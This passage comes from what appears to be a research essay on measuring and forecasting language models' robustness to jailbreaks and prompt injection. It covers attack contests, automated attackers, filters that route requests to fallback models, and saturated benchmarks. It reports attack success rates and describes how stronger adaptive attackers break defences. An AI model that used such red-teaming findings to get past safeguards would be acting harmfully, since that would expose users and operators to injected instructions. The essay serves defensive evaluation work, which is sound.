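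Expert hours also become a less complete measure once attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who uses such a tool may need fewer hours even if the model is no easier to attack, because compute has replaced some of the expert's work.

### What public contests show about capability

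Contests involve far more attackers than a company can hire. In the 2025 contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate specific policies. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and contestants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation. When the organizers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models' failure rates approached 100% within ten queries. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

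Dziemian and colleagues report a later prompt injection contest and compare each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They calculate the rate as successful attacks divided by all chats, including those the contestant gave up on. The correlation was −0.31 with a p-value of 0.3. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the pattern could easily be chance.

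Those two numbers imply a sample of about 13 models and a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.74 to +0.29. The contest results are therefore consistent with anything from a strong protective effect of capability to a mildly harmful one. Reliably detecting a correlation of −0.31 would take about 80 models. Davies found an equally weak link for jailbreaks, with an R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude.

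The pattern is clearer within some model families. In the contest, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% with the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. In the July system card, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable variant, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Models released together may share much of their training, which would make the effect of capability easier to isolate.

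Even within a family, a more capable model can be easier to attack. In Anthropic's July browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, although Sonnet 5 is the least capable of the three. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training recipe matter more than capability. This casts doubt on the forecast that human attackers will increasingly fail as models pass human test scores, because that forecast is based on capability alone.

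### Why these results are not points on the curves

To place a new model on a fitted curve, you need to know its parameter count, pretraining compute or adversarial-training compute, depending on what the horizontal axis measures. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose these figures. When the attack success rate falls from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic used ten times as much defence compute, found a better method, or changed something else, and each explanation implies a different slope.

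Filters also make the vertical axis ambiguous. In the September tests, a classifier that detects cyber misuse could pass a request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also ran Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but that rate almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

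A filter can also lower the attack success rate without changing the model. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's filters together cut the rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they have the same size and training history but could have different attack success rates.

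The attack set also changes, and models drop out of the comparison. Attacks from a contest tend to work best on the models they were tailored to, so Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark for models that had been contest targets. This makes the comparison between current models fairer, but it removes some of the older models needed for a long trend.

Benchmarks disappear too. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI likewise reported in July 2026 that their latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Retiring a saturated test makes sense for a company that wants to compare its models, but it ends the series just as attack success rates get low enough to show whether the curve flattens to a floor.

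Ordinary errors also make results harder to interpret. Gray Swan discovered that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had run with thinking on, because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 on computer use, the published rate without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% after the correction. Other conditions changed between the two tests, but the rate with thinking fell slightly, so the setting probably explains most of the increase. A study of the effect of reasoning based on the July figures would have found no effect.

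### Low success rates from weak attacks

The same model can look almost secure or almost defenceless, depending on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke most of the 12 defences mentioned earlier with adapted attacks, showing that the original test results had mainly reflected the weakness of the attacks used. Google uses strong optimized attacks in its own tests because, as its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains, weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

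Anthropic's cards contain a recent example. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with thinking turned on and no special filters for prompt injection.

| Model | July, original attacker | September, original attacker | September, stronger attacker |
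|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 9.26% | 56.87% |

For Opus 5, the stronger attacker raised the odds of success about 360-fold. The smaller increase between July and September probably came from the classifier, which by then was passing more than half of the answered requests to Opus 4.8.

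The ranking also changed, with Opus 5 more robust than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but less robust against the stronger one. A trend fitted through these two models would therefore change direction with the attacker. The comparison still includes the older fallback model, which accounted for every success recorded against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier routed the requests and may have sent the most dangerous ones to the fallback model.

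Anthropic treats the 90.93% rate as the result of a stress test with a "highly permissive" threat model. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers usually don't know the exact task and risk detection if they try 200 times, so the rate doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. With prompt injection filters turned on, the rate for Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, although at least one attempt still succeeded in every scenario.

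For a scaling curve, the absolute level matters less than whether every model faces an equally strong attack. On a curve measured only with the original attacker, attack success could approach zero even though a better attacker would still succeed most of the time.

### What a real test would need

A developer could test an extrapolated curve by publishing a forecast before training a larger model. The forecast should give the formula, the data used to fit it, a range for the attack success rate, and the result that would count against the forecast. Canale's reanalysis used this kind of advance registration for existing data. For a new model, advance registration would also prevent the developer from later choosing the benchmark that shows the most improvement.

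The forecast would have to be for a model from the same family as the smaller ones, trained with the same recipe. The developer would publish the model's parameter count, pretraining tokens and defence compute. If these numbers were too sensitive to publish, an independent tester could hold them and report only whether the forecast was right.

One attack test would use the same attack strings and test items for every model, with the developer never training on them, to measure progress against known attacks. A second would let the attacker adapt to each model separately, using the same method and compute budget, to detect a defence that had only learned to recognize old attacks. Both tests should run with and without filters and report attack success at several budgets, in FLOP where possible and in number of attempts. The results should separately list any requests that go to another model.

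The sample size should depend on which forecasts the test has to distinguish. The next table compares the power-law forecast with the true rate at larger model sizes for the invented curve from the opening section, which has a floor of 2%. The last column gives the approximate number of independent items needed for an 80% chance of rejecting the power law at the 5% significance level.

| Tenfold steps beyond the largest fitted model | Power-law forecast | True rate | Items needed |
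|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5,200 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1,400 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 250 |

These numbers are calculated as if the power-law forecast were exact, so a real test would need more items. A forecast for a model ten times larger takes the least training compute to check but needs the most test items, because the two formulas' predictions still differ only slightly at that size.

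Repeated attempts at a few scenarios can't replace independent items. In the July computer-use test, attackers made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on and succeeded about 15 times, all in one of the 14 scenarios. With a different set of scenarios, the success rate could have been zero or several times higher. The tester should therefore publish the number of successes and attempts for each item, along with the judge's error rate on a human-checked sample.

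A developer could start by leaving the largest model it already has out of the curve fit and registering a forecast of that model's robustness before attacking it. This would show whether the method can predict even one unseen model, though it wouldn't test a forecast for frontier scale.
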